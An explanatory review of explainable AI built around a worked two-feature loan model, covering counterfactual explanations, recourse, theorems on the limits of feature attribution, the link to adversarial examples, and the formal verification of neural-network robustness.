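# Whether AI model behaviour can be explained to users and its decision boundaries predicted

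## Explanations, counterfactuals and decision boundaries

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. The need for it is as old as computer programs that give advice. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). MYCIN was comparatively easy to explain because people had written its rules by hand. Today's models learn from data, and what they learn is stored in thousands or billions of numerical weights that people did not write and cannot read as rules.

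Someone whose application a model has turned down wants to know why, and what would have changed the result. Whoever deploys the model wants to know beforehand where its answers change and where it fails. Both questions concern the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one answer to another.

### A loan model with two inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a few classes. Suppose a bank's classifier sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" using two features (input variables), yearly income and savings, both in thousands. It approves a loan when 2 × income + savings is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 80, so the classifier refuses the loan. On a chart with income along one axis and savings along the other, every applicant is a point, and the decision boundary is the straight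 line where the score is exactly 100. Real models usually have many more features, and their boundaries can bend.

The bank could give this applicant a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, a common method, measures contributions against an average. If the average applicant has an income of 45 and savings of 30, and therefore scores 120, this applicant is 40 points below average, and SHAP attributes 30 of those points to income and 10 to savings. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model around the applicant's point and reports its weights, which here would be about 2 and 1. The numbers differ because the methods measure different things. The bank could instead send a short list of the features that mattered most, which here would say that her income and savings were too low. US credit law requires lenders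 to give something of this kind. All of these explanations can be accurate and still leave the applicant unable to work out that she is 20 points short.

A counterfactual explanation fills that gap by stating how the input would have to differ for the model to give a different output. An example is "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan". A counterfactual is valid if running the model on the altered input does change the output. This one is valid because 2 × 40 + 20 = 100, which is enough for approval. Changing only the income to 38 gives 96, so the same claim about an income of 38 would be invalid. Savings of 40 would also win approval, as would an income of 38 together with savings of 24. The three approved points are 10, 20 and about 8.9 from the applicant in straight-line distance on the chart. The last is the minimal counterfactual, which is the valid counterfactual closest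 to the original input under a stated measure of distance.

The applicant may not be able to reach any of these points. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the outcome she wants from a fixed model by changing features that she can change. Suppose our applicant lives on a pension of 30 and could raise her savings to at most 30. Her score could then never exceed 90. All three counterfactuals would remain valid, but she couldn't act on any of them. The refusal would be a fixed prediction, an output that no change open to the person would alter.

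A counterfactual describes a profile that would have won the loan, but even an applicant who can act also needs to know which actions would produce that profile. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate questions, and answering the second requires knowing how the features affect one another. If our applicant saves a fifth of any rise in pay, each extra thousand of income adds 2.2 points to her score instead of 2, so she needs a rise of about 9.1 thousand instead of the 10 thousand in the counterfactual. The survey also distinguishes plausible changes from actionable ones. A doctoral student refused a US visa may be right that an otherwise similar student born elsewhere would have got one, but he cannot change his birthplace.

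### The same distance as a measure of robustness

The bank's staff want to know how far the applicant's figures could drift, through typing errors, rounding or a late pay slip, before the answer changed. This is the robustness radius, the largest distance an input can be moved in any direction without changing the model's output. For our applicant it is 8.9, the distance to the minimal counterfactual, because no closer input changes the output. The same calculation therefore explains a decision by its nearest alternative and measures how stable that decision is, provided both use the same distance measure.

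*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a formula for the smallest change that brings an input to the decision boundary of any linear classifier. If the model is f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f(x) = 0, the change is −f(x)·w/‖w‖², a step straight towards the boundary. In the loan model, w is (2, 1), f(x) is 80 − 100 = −20 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the step is 4 × (2, 1), or 8 more income and 4 more savings. Its length is √80, about 8.9. For a curved boundary, the paper's algorithm treats the model as linear around the current point, takes this step, and repeats until the output flips.

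The repeated version is not guaranteed to find the nearest flip. A flip found by any search shows only that the radius is no larger than the distance to that flip. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, DeepFool found that changes averaging about 0.2% of the image's own size (both measured as straight-line lengths) changed the answers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. A cruder search method had given a figure of 4.7%. Showing that the radius is at least a certain size requires a certificate, which is a proof that the output stays the same for every input within a stated distance. The proof is short for the loan model. A move of length r can raise the score by at most √5 × r, so no move shorter than 20/√5 ≈ 8.9 can supply the missing 20 points. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks.

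GoogLeNet's mistakes come from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong. Mathematically, these look like counterfactuals, and researchers have argued about whether the two differ. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and bound how far their solutions can differ otherwise. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the formal equivalence and ask why only counterfactuals seem to explain anything. They answer that a counterfactual's changes have to be ones a person can interpret, such as "8 more income", rather than a faint shift in thousands of pixels.

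Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ formally. An adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning that the model's output differs from the true answer, while a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example often doesn't have to be. He imagines a bank whose form asks about pets, and an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more than she owns. His first point is even clearer in our loan model. An income of 38 and savings of 24 are good targets for an applicant who goes on to earn and save that much, but if she only enters those figures on the form, she has deceived the model. Both cases fall at the same point on the chart, so telling them apart requires knowing the applicant's true income and savings.

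### The proposal of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

The idea of giving counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions owes most to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They were writing about whether the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and they argued that an explanation need not describe a model's inner workings. Knowing which outside facts a decision depended on would be enough for a person to learn why it went against her, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change next time. The underlying notion comes from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed "if A had been so, B would have been so" in terms of the closest possible world in which A holds. In computer science, David Martens and Foster Provost had already explained why a classifier labelled a web page "adult"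 by finding words whose removal would undo the label.

To find a counterfactual x′ for an original input x, with a model f and a target output y′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target output, and the second, d, penalises distance from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. In the loan model, with a target score of 100, straight-line distance and a λ of 0.01, the best x′ is the original applicant, who scores 80, because the distance penalty for any change outweighs the reduction in loss. With λ at 0.1 the solution scores about 97.8, and with λ at 1 about 99.8. These scores are still below 100, so the bank would refuse the applicant, and one has to run the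 model on a candidate x′ before calling it valid.

The formula leaves d open, and the choice matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted Manhattan distance as a sensible first choice. It divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adds up the results. Changes to widely varying features therefore count for less. The method also tends to alter few features at once, which makes the result easier to put into words. If the typical variation is 10 for income and 40 for savings, the loan applicant's three counterfactuals compare as follows.

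| Counterfactual | Straight-line distance | Manhattan distance | Weighted Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, savings 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Income 30, savings 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Income 38, savings 24 | 8.9 | 12 | 0.9 |

"The smallest change that would have got you the loan" has no meaning until someone has decided how to measure the size of a change, and the answer differs from one measure to another. The same is true of the robustness radius.

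Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain straight-line distance, one student's counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6. The answers became readable with the weighted Manhattan distance and race restricted to the two values in the data. One black student, who had scored 28 on the exam, would have had an average prediction with a score of 33.5 and if white. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies.

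The method treats features as independent, an assumption Karimi and colleagues reject. Wachter and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that people will use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records. The assumption seems reasonable for that purpose, because a wrong income entry does not change the savings entry. It is a poor assumption for giving advice, because a real change in income may well change savings too.

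### Who wants explanations, and how they might reduce harm

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes developers, who want to debug a model, from professionals such as doctors, who have to decide how far to trust its advice, and people affected by its outputs, who want recourse or a way to contest them. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adds regulators, judges and auditors, who examine a system after the fact, and counts workers' and consumers' organisations among those affected.

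Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that engineers checking their own models were the main users of explanations at the time. Feature attributions were by far the most common type. Of the eight deployed uses the paper tabulates, one involved counterfactuals, also for engineers.

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations, beginning with greater acceptance of the system. Acceptance benefits whoever sells the system, but it reduces harm only if the system deserves it. There seem to be four ways an explanation could reduce harm, and the explanation must meet different requirements for each.

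A counterfactual explanation could expose an error or a bias. If our applicant earns 45 but the bank's file lists 30, she can see at once from "an income of 40 would have been enough" that the file is wrong. But Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistics to be more useful than explanations of single decisions for detecting bias across a population.

An explanation could also let someone challenge a decision, provided that somebody has the power to reverse it and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the model's output. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who contests that reason wastes her appeal. Even a faithful explanation is not always enough. In another of their examples, a lender shows an applicant a true counterfactual about income,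 job tenure and loan size, but withholds the equally true one that she would have been approved if she were a man.

A counterfactual explanation can show an applicant how to get a better outcome from a bank only if the model would give that outcome after the suggested changes, the applicant can make those changes, and the bank still uses the same model when the applicant reapplies.

Finally, explanations can warn against misplaced trust, which matters most to professionals who take advice from a model. This is hard to do well, because the explanation has to make its reader less inclined to follow the model, but only when the model is wrong. Following a model's wrong advice is called overreliance. Martens and colleagues worry that explanations increase it, for instance when a doctor accepts a bad recommendation because the explanation fits what she already believed. They argue from constructed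 cases, so this is more a reason to run experiments than a finding.

Developers and auditors can also test simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs on new or altered inputs. Somebody who knows the loan formula can predict every case, but somebody who has seen only "an income of 40 would have been enough" may well conclude that everyone with an income of 40 gets a loan. An applicant with that income and savings of 10 scores 90 and is refused. The explanation is valid, and minimal under one reasonable distance, but it can still mislead an observer about other applicants.

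### What changes with a language model

Much of this carries over badly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in and produce text. A loan application written as a letter has no income axis, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two letters. Replacing a word with a synonym and deleting a "not" are both one-word edits, but the second can reverse the meaning. No one has a complete list of the inputs that such a model will receive.

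A language model's output can also vary when the input stays the same. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so the same application letter might be refused seven times in ten and approved the other three. The decision boundary can still be defined as the point where the more probable answer changes, but a single run is not enough to establish whether a counterfactual is valid.

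Unlike a loan formula, a language model can be asked to explain in words why it gave an answer, including what would have changed that answer. For a layperson, this self-explanation is surely the most natural kind of explanation, but it is generated by the same process as the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that it is faithful. A user can at least test a claim about what would have changed the answer by altering the input accordingly and rerunning the model enough times to allow for randomness.

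## What has been proved about explanations

Some limits on explanations follow from mathematics alone. The main theorems concern models whose inputs are lists of numbers, like the loan model. Many of them show only that a method of explanation must fail for at least one model, so a bank can fairly reply that its own model may not be one of those. The strength of that reply depends on how unusual a model has to be for the method to fail.

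### Recourse without sudden jumps

An applicant who uses a feature attribution as advice needs it to point towards a change that would help her. It also seems reasonable to want an attribution that doesn't change abruptly when her figures change slightly, because otherwise two nearly identical applicants could get very different advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can do both, even when the model's score has no sudden jumps.

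Let f(x) be the model's score for an input x. A person can read the attribution that a method gives x, written φ(x), as a direction, so that a positive number for income means "raise your income". Suppose she can move her input by at most a distance δ and wants the score to reach a target. Write T(x) for the set of inputs within her reach that meet the target. The method is *recourse sensitive* if, for every x where T(x) is not empty,

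φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0.

If she has recourse, the attribution must point directly towards an input that would satisfy her, but it can be any such input and the attribution can have any length. If she has no recourse, the attribution can be anything. The method is *continuous* if a small enough change in x always produces only a small change in φ(x). Fokkema and colleagues call continuity "robustness", but it describes the explanation, whereas the robustness radius concerns the model's output.

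Their running example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. A version with one feature is enough to prove a case of the theorem. Let x be the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background. The contrast is f(x) = |x|, the website accepts a picture when f(x) is at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.5.

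At x = −0.8 the user can reach anything from −2.3 to 0.7. The only acceptable values in that range lie between −2.3 and −1, so the attribution has to be negative. By symmetry, it has to be positive at x = 0.8. If the attribution is continuous, it must therefore be zero at some point c between −0.8 and 0.8. But the picture at c has recourse, because every point in that interval is within 1 of either −1 or 1. A zero attribution would meet the definition only if c were already acceptable, which it isn't because |c| is less than 1. So no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous for this model.

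The argument works for this f only when the limit on how far users can shift x, here 1.5, is at least 1 and below 2. If users could shift x by less than 1, pictures near the middle would have no recourse, and the attribution could pass through zero there without breaking the rule. If they could shift it by 2 or more, "raise x" would work for every rejected picture, and a method that always gave that advice would be continuous. For any other limit, stretching or squeezing the V-shaped graph of |x| produces a model with the same problem. The general theorem covers any positive limit and any number of features, as well as people who want their score to rise by some amount instead of reaching a fixed target.

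Each method must fail to provide either recourse or continuity for some inputs. A minimal counterfactual, read as the step from the original input, always provides recourse where there is any, so its advice must sometimes jump between nearby inputs. For a picture at −0.01 the advice is to go down to −1, and for one at 0.01 it is to go up to 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over random points near the input, is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For f(x) = x² it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where a step in either direction would raise the score. Fokkema and colleagues also ran LIME, SHAP and several slope-based methods on small greyscale profile pictures. For one rejected picture, every method gave all the pixels the same attribution. Following it would have left the contrast unchanged, although darkening the background could have got the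 picture accepted.

The jump seems much less harmful than the other failure. Two almost identical people get opposite advice, but each person's advice works. Fokkema and colleagues also prioritize recourse.

The conflict disappears if the inputs that meet the target form a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) and people are free to change every feature. Each refused input then has a single nearest approved input, which moves smoothly as the refused input moves, so the minimal counterfactual has both properties. The approved side of the loan model's boundary is convex, but the set of acceptable pictures isn't, because it has two pieces with a gap between them.

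With one feature, a lender can avoid this problem by using a model whose score never falls as the feature rises, because the right advice is then always "more". With two features, such as income and savings, this approach can fail. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income or savings reaches 40, so that f is the larger of the two, and applicants can move by at most 11 in straight-line distance. An applicant with an income of 32 and savings of 28 can win approval only through income, and one with 28 and 32 only through savings. Everyone on the line between them has recourse, but not by raising both equally. From 30 and 30, a move of 11 split equally brings each to about 37.8, and the bank still refuses. A continuous attribution would have to pass through useless directions like this one between the first applicant and the second.

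Either-or rules are not unusual, so the reply that real models may avoid the bad cases looks weak here. Fokkema and colleagues expect problems in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks, but they did not measure how many people would be affected. If the target is fixed and there are no restrictions on what people can change, the inputs where the counterfactual jumps take up zero volume. However, everyone close to such an input has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

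Changing the form of the explanation is more promising. The bank could list all the directions that work ("an income of 40, or savings of 40"). Continuity is easier to achieve for sets of directions than for a single one, and an applicant would probably prefer the list anyway. The website could describe its rule using a more abstract feature and tell everyone to increase the contrast. Fokkema and colleagues offer both only as preliminary ideas.

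### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

An attribution can be used as evidence about the model rather than as advice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large family of methods, using an attribution to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

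The theorem assumes that the method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It also assumes that the method is linear, meaning that adding two models together also adds their attributions. Finally, it assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

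With one feature, completeness is enough to cause the problem. In this example, savings in the loan model are fixed at 20, and incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 are equally common. A second model gives the same scores, except that the scores for incomes of 20 and 40 are swapped.

| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 100 |
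| Altered model | 100 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 140 | 100 |

Suppose an applicant has an income of 30. Income is the only feature that varies, so any complete method with the average as its baseline gives income an attribution of 80 − 100 = −20 in both models. Raising her income to 40 gets her approved in the loan model but lowers her score to 60 in the altered model. Someone who sees only the −20 can't tell which model produced it, so they must use the same rule for both when guessing whether the rise would help. If they guess "yes" with probability p, they are right about the loan model with probability p and about the altered model with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

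Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for models with many features, but they show only that some pairs of models in the class have matching attributions and opposite behaviour. The proof doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people about the models that lenders use. SHAP need not mislead at all when the model is linear. The original loan applicant's income was 15 below the average and its attribution was −30, so dividing the attribution by the difference in income gives the weight of 2. But she has to know that the model is linear, and the lender could just as well have told her the weights. A lender can also rule out the altered model by guaranteeing that more income never lowers the score, but the applicant then needs only the guarantee, not the attribution, to know which way to change her income.

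Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the inputs one is curious about. A single run at an income of 40 is enough to distinguish the two models in the table. This amounts to testing a counterfactual, which is easy for anyone with access to the model, but applicants usually don't have access.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem's altered model is contrived, and that a single number per feature was never likely to capture a very irregular function. It also contains impossibility results for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. For example, suppose a lender approves an application only if a payslip and an identity document are both on file. Removing either document loses the approval, so each should get an attribution of 1. But removing both also loses only one approval, while their attributions add up to 2. Any other pair of attributions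 is wrong for at least one of the three removals.

Giving the two documents a single score as a group solves this problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* includes a positive result for grouped attributions. Rules that require several things at once are common, so this failure would matter to a bank in practice.

### Features that stand in for each other

Correlated features cause a separate problem for reason lists, because ranking the features means deciding which of two near-duplicates matters more. Suppose the bank's past customers all had savings equal to their income. The rules "2 × income + savings" and "income + 2 × savings" then give each of them the same score, and no amount of such data can show which rule is better. For an applicant with 30 of each, in a population that averages 45 of each, SHAP assigns −30 to income and −15 to savings under the first rule, and −15 to income and −30 to savings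 under the second. If the bank retrained its model and it learned the second rule instead of the first, her main reason for refusal would change from income to savings, even though both rules give every past customer the same score.

No ranking method can both match each model's attributions and give the same complete ranking for all equally good models, because one model puts income first and the other puts savings first. A ranking can meet both conditions only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. The argument holds for every attribution method, provided that two equally good models order a pair of features differently. Such pairs are easy to find when features are exact duplicates. When features are less strongly correlated and there is plenty of data, one rule may be clearly better, and retraining may then keep producing it.

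Averaging the attributions over many retrained models would produce the tie, with about −22.5 for each feature. An auditor who wants to know what the bank's data support should probably prefer this average. But the applicant is better off with the unstable attribution of the model that refused her. That model gave her a score of 90 under "2 × income + savings", so 5 more income would have been enough for approval, but 5 more savings would not.

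### Counterfactuals and attacks on the same model

A counterfactual avoids some of these difficulties, since one can check it by running the model. Its own weakness is that an attacker may be computing the same thing. Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how close the two computations are for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b. They took the method of Wachter and colleagues in a version that minimises

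(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where s is the target score. A larger λ here penalises distance more, the reverse of its role in the original formula. For a linear score, the best step away from x simplifies to

(s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ).

DeepFool's step is −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². If the target is the boundary itself (s = 0), the two steps point in the same direction and differ only by the λ in the denominator. In the loan model, λ = 1 gives 6.7 more income and 3.3 more savings, λ = 0.1 gives 7.8 and 3.9, and DeepFool gives 8 and 4. The steps become identical as λ shrinks to zero. The paper also gives a non-zero λ at which they should coincide, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). This looks like a mistake, because in the loan model that λ is 1.25, which leaves the applicant with a score of 96, short of the boundary. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves along w, by a multiple that the attacker sets,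 so it gives the same step at the right setting.

These results hold for all linear scores. For a curved boundary, they apply only to a linear approximation around the input, which may become inaccurate for a real network before the answer flips. They also cover only particular algorithms, so they cannot show whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same kind of thing.

Requiring a counterfactual to look like a real applicant is sensible when it serves as advice, but it doesn't distinguish counterfactuals from attacks, because some attacks also produce realistic data. Some counterfactual methods meet this requirement by using a generative model, which learns to produce realistic data from a compressed description. They search for the smallest change to the description that flips the answer. An attack known as the natural adversarial example does the same. Pawelczyk and colleagues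 prove that one such counterfactual method and this attack solve the same problem when they share a generative model and the counterfactual method holds no features fixed. In their experiments, on data from fields such as lending and criminal justice, these two methods also gave more similar results than the other pairs of methods compared.

Freiesleben offers a better criterion, which is whether the model's new answer is wrong. He imagines a postal service that uses a model to read handwritten digits. If someone redraws the lower-left stroke of a six until the model reads a five, the new answer is reasonable, and the change shows what the model responds to. If someone instead scatters dots around a zero until the model reads a five, the new answer is wrong. Applying the criterion requires somebody who knows the right answer. Anyone can check a digit by looking at it, but the right answer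 to a loan application might depend on whether the applicant would repay, which nobody knows when the bank decides.

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changes to the input mean to people. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the internal layers represent. This could be hard. According to one theory of adversarial examples that Freiesleben reviews, models rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that people don't use. A counterfactual expressed in such patterns would be true of the model but mean nothing to the person who received it.

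The likeness also has a practical drawback. Freiesleben notes that explanations can reveal enough about a model for someone to attack it. A bank therefore has a reason to prefer counterfactuals about features it can verify.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Even when a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how fast the worst-case work of finding an explanation grows with the size of the model and the number of features. The inputs consist of yes/no features, so the minimal counterfactual is the one that changes the fewest features.

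For a linear model, it is easy to find the fewest changes to an application that would flip the decision. An algorithm can rank the possible changes by how much each would help, then make them in that order until the output flips. It is also easy for a decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions and follows the branches to a decision. For each branch that ends in the other decision, the algorithm counts the answers the applicant would have to change, then picks the branch with the fewest.

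Neural networks have no such shortcut. One artificial neuron can check whether at least one of several conditions holds, and another can check whether every neuron in a set is active. A small network can therefore represent a long logical puzzle of the form "(A or not B) and (B or C) and so on", approving only inputs that solve it. Finding any input the network approves then means solving the puzzle. Puzzles of this form are NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

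Barceló and colleagues also studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. For example, "She has no income and no savings" might be a sufficient reason for a refusal. They also considered how to count the ways of filling in unknown features that would leave the output unchanged.

| Model | Fewest changes that flip the output | Smallest sufficient reason | Counting the ways to fill in unknown features |
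|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Neural network | Hard | Harder still | Hard |

The table suggests that how interpretable a linear model or decision tree is depends on what one wants to know, though people often call these models interpretable as if that were a single property. For a decision tree, it is easy to find what would have changed the decision, but finding the shortest guarantee of the decision is NP-complete.

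Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that exact SHAP values are hard to compute even for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and even when all the features are independent. The difficulty comes from converting the score into a probability. Explaining the score itself takes only a subtraction and a multiplication per feature.

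All the "hard" entries describe the worst case. They show that no known method is fast on every network, but most real networks could still be manageable. Difficulty also depends on the number of features. A bank can try all 1,024 possible inputs to a model with ten yes/no features, but with a few hundred features it has to rely on a search that takes shortcuts, as DeepFool does. Such a search often finds a valid counterfactual quickly, but certifying that the counterfactual is minimal is difficult for networks.

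## What can be proved about a model's boundary and robustness

Formal verification tries to prove that the decision boundary is at least a certain distance from an input, which a search such as DeepFool cannot do. A program called a verifier takes a property, such as "no input within distance ε of this one changes the output", and looks for either a proof that it holds or a counterexample, meaning an input within ε that changes the output. If the verifier runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

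Verifiers usually measure distance by the largest change in any single feature. The inputs within ε form a box, in which each feature can independently move up or down by up to ε. Running the verifier at several values of ε gives bounds on the robustness radius, which is at least the largest ε with a certificate and at most the smallest ε with a counterexample.

### Bounds for a tiny network

Neural networks alternate weighted sums with simple non-linear steps. The most common such step is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU neurons:

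f = 7 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y)

The model outputs "yes" when its score f is positive. At x = 0 and y = 0, f is 7. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays "yes" for all x and y between −2 and 2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of values at each step of the network from the ranges at the step before. The sum x + y lies between −4 and 4, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 4. The second ReLU has the same range. The score is therefore at least 7 − 4 − 4 = −1. This bound is too low to prove that the score stays positive, although the true minimum is 3. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, but the first reaches 4 only when y is 2, and the second only when y is −2.

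Errors of this kind multiply with depth. Suppose a network has no ReLUs and each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. If the initial inputs x and y lie between −2 and 2, the first output after two layers is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which lies between −4 and 4, but interval bounds give −8 to 8. Each further pair of layers doubles the error, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

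Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into pieces. If y is between 0 and 2, then x − y is at most 2, and the score is at least 7 − 4 − 2 = 1. If y is between −2 and 0, the other neuron is at most 2, and the score is again at least 1. Both halves are safe, so the proof is complete. A verifier can also split on whether each ReLU outputs zero or its own input. That gives four cases here, and f is linear in each. When both neurons are active, for example, f = 7 − 2x, which is at least 3.

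Another improvement is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. For z between −4 and 4, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 4)/2. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives x + 4, which is at most 6, because the y terms cancel. The score is therefore at least 7 − 6 = 1, without any splitting.

| Method | Lower bound on the score when ε = 2 | Proves "yes" for every ε below |
|---|---|---|
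| Interval bounds | −1 | 1.75 |
| Interval bounds, split at y = 0 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Linear formulas | 1 | 2.33 |
| All four ReLU cases | 3 | 3.5 |

The robustness radius of this network is 3.5. A method that uses less computation certifies a smaller distance, so a small certified distance may result from a weak proof rather than a fragile model.

### Aircraft networks and the verification competition

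Two neurons give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Like the proof about minimal counterfactuals, theirs encodes a logical puzzle as a network. For example, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) can check the condition "A or B or C", because it outputs 1 when a, b and c are all 0, and 0 when at least one of them is 1.

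This is again a worst-case result. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the algorithm lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistency as it goes. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed.

Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons, each about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle. One property they checked is that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers a whole region of flight situations, which is more useful to an engineer than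 a guarantee around one input. Some proofs took days, and others never finished.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs them on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

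The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate is weak evidence about networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. The proposers of some other sets deliberately made them harder than average by removing the images that a simple method could certify. On one of these, with 200 small photographs and networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 160.

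How hard a network is to verify depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on how many weights it has. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 problems about image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights, but those networks have only five inputs. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and classifies full-size photographs, and in some of its 18 problems only one pixel can change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same largest network for the year before. Speed has improved more visibly than network size. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) presents an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the input region where no counterexample can lie, and reports that it can cut running time by more than half when proving that certain controllers are stable.

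Language models, which are transformers with billions of weights, are far outside this range. The competition's two transformers for classifying images have about 70,000 weights and two or three layers. Their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible, and the transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly.

### The price of a certificate

Engineers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way with recent methods. Each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255, and an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

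| Test images | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. A change of two steps in 255 is hard for a person to see, yet about a third of the CIFAR-10 images have no certificate even at that distance. Training for a distance four times as large lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. A bank or hospital would accept that loss only if it valued the guarantee very highly.

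The undecided cases also make it hard to compare models. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but its figure would rise to 74.6% if all its undecided images turned out to be robust, while the narrower network could reach at most 72.6%. These results therefore don't show which of the two is more robust.

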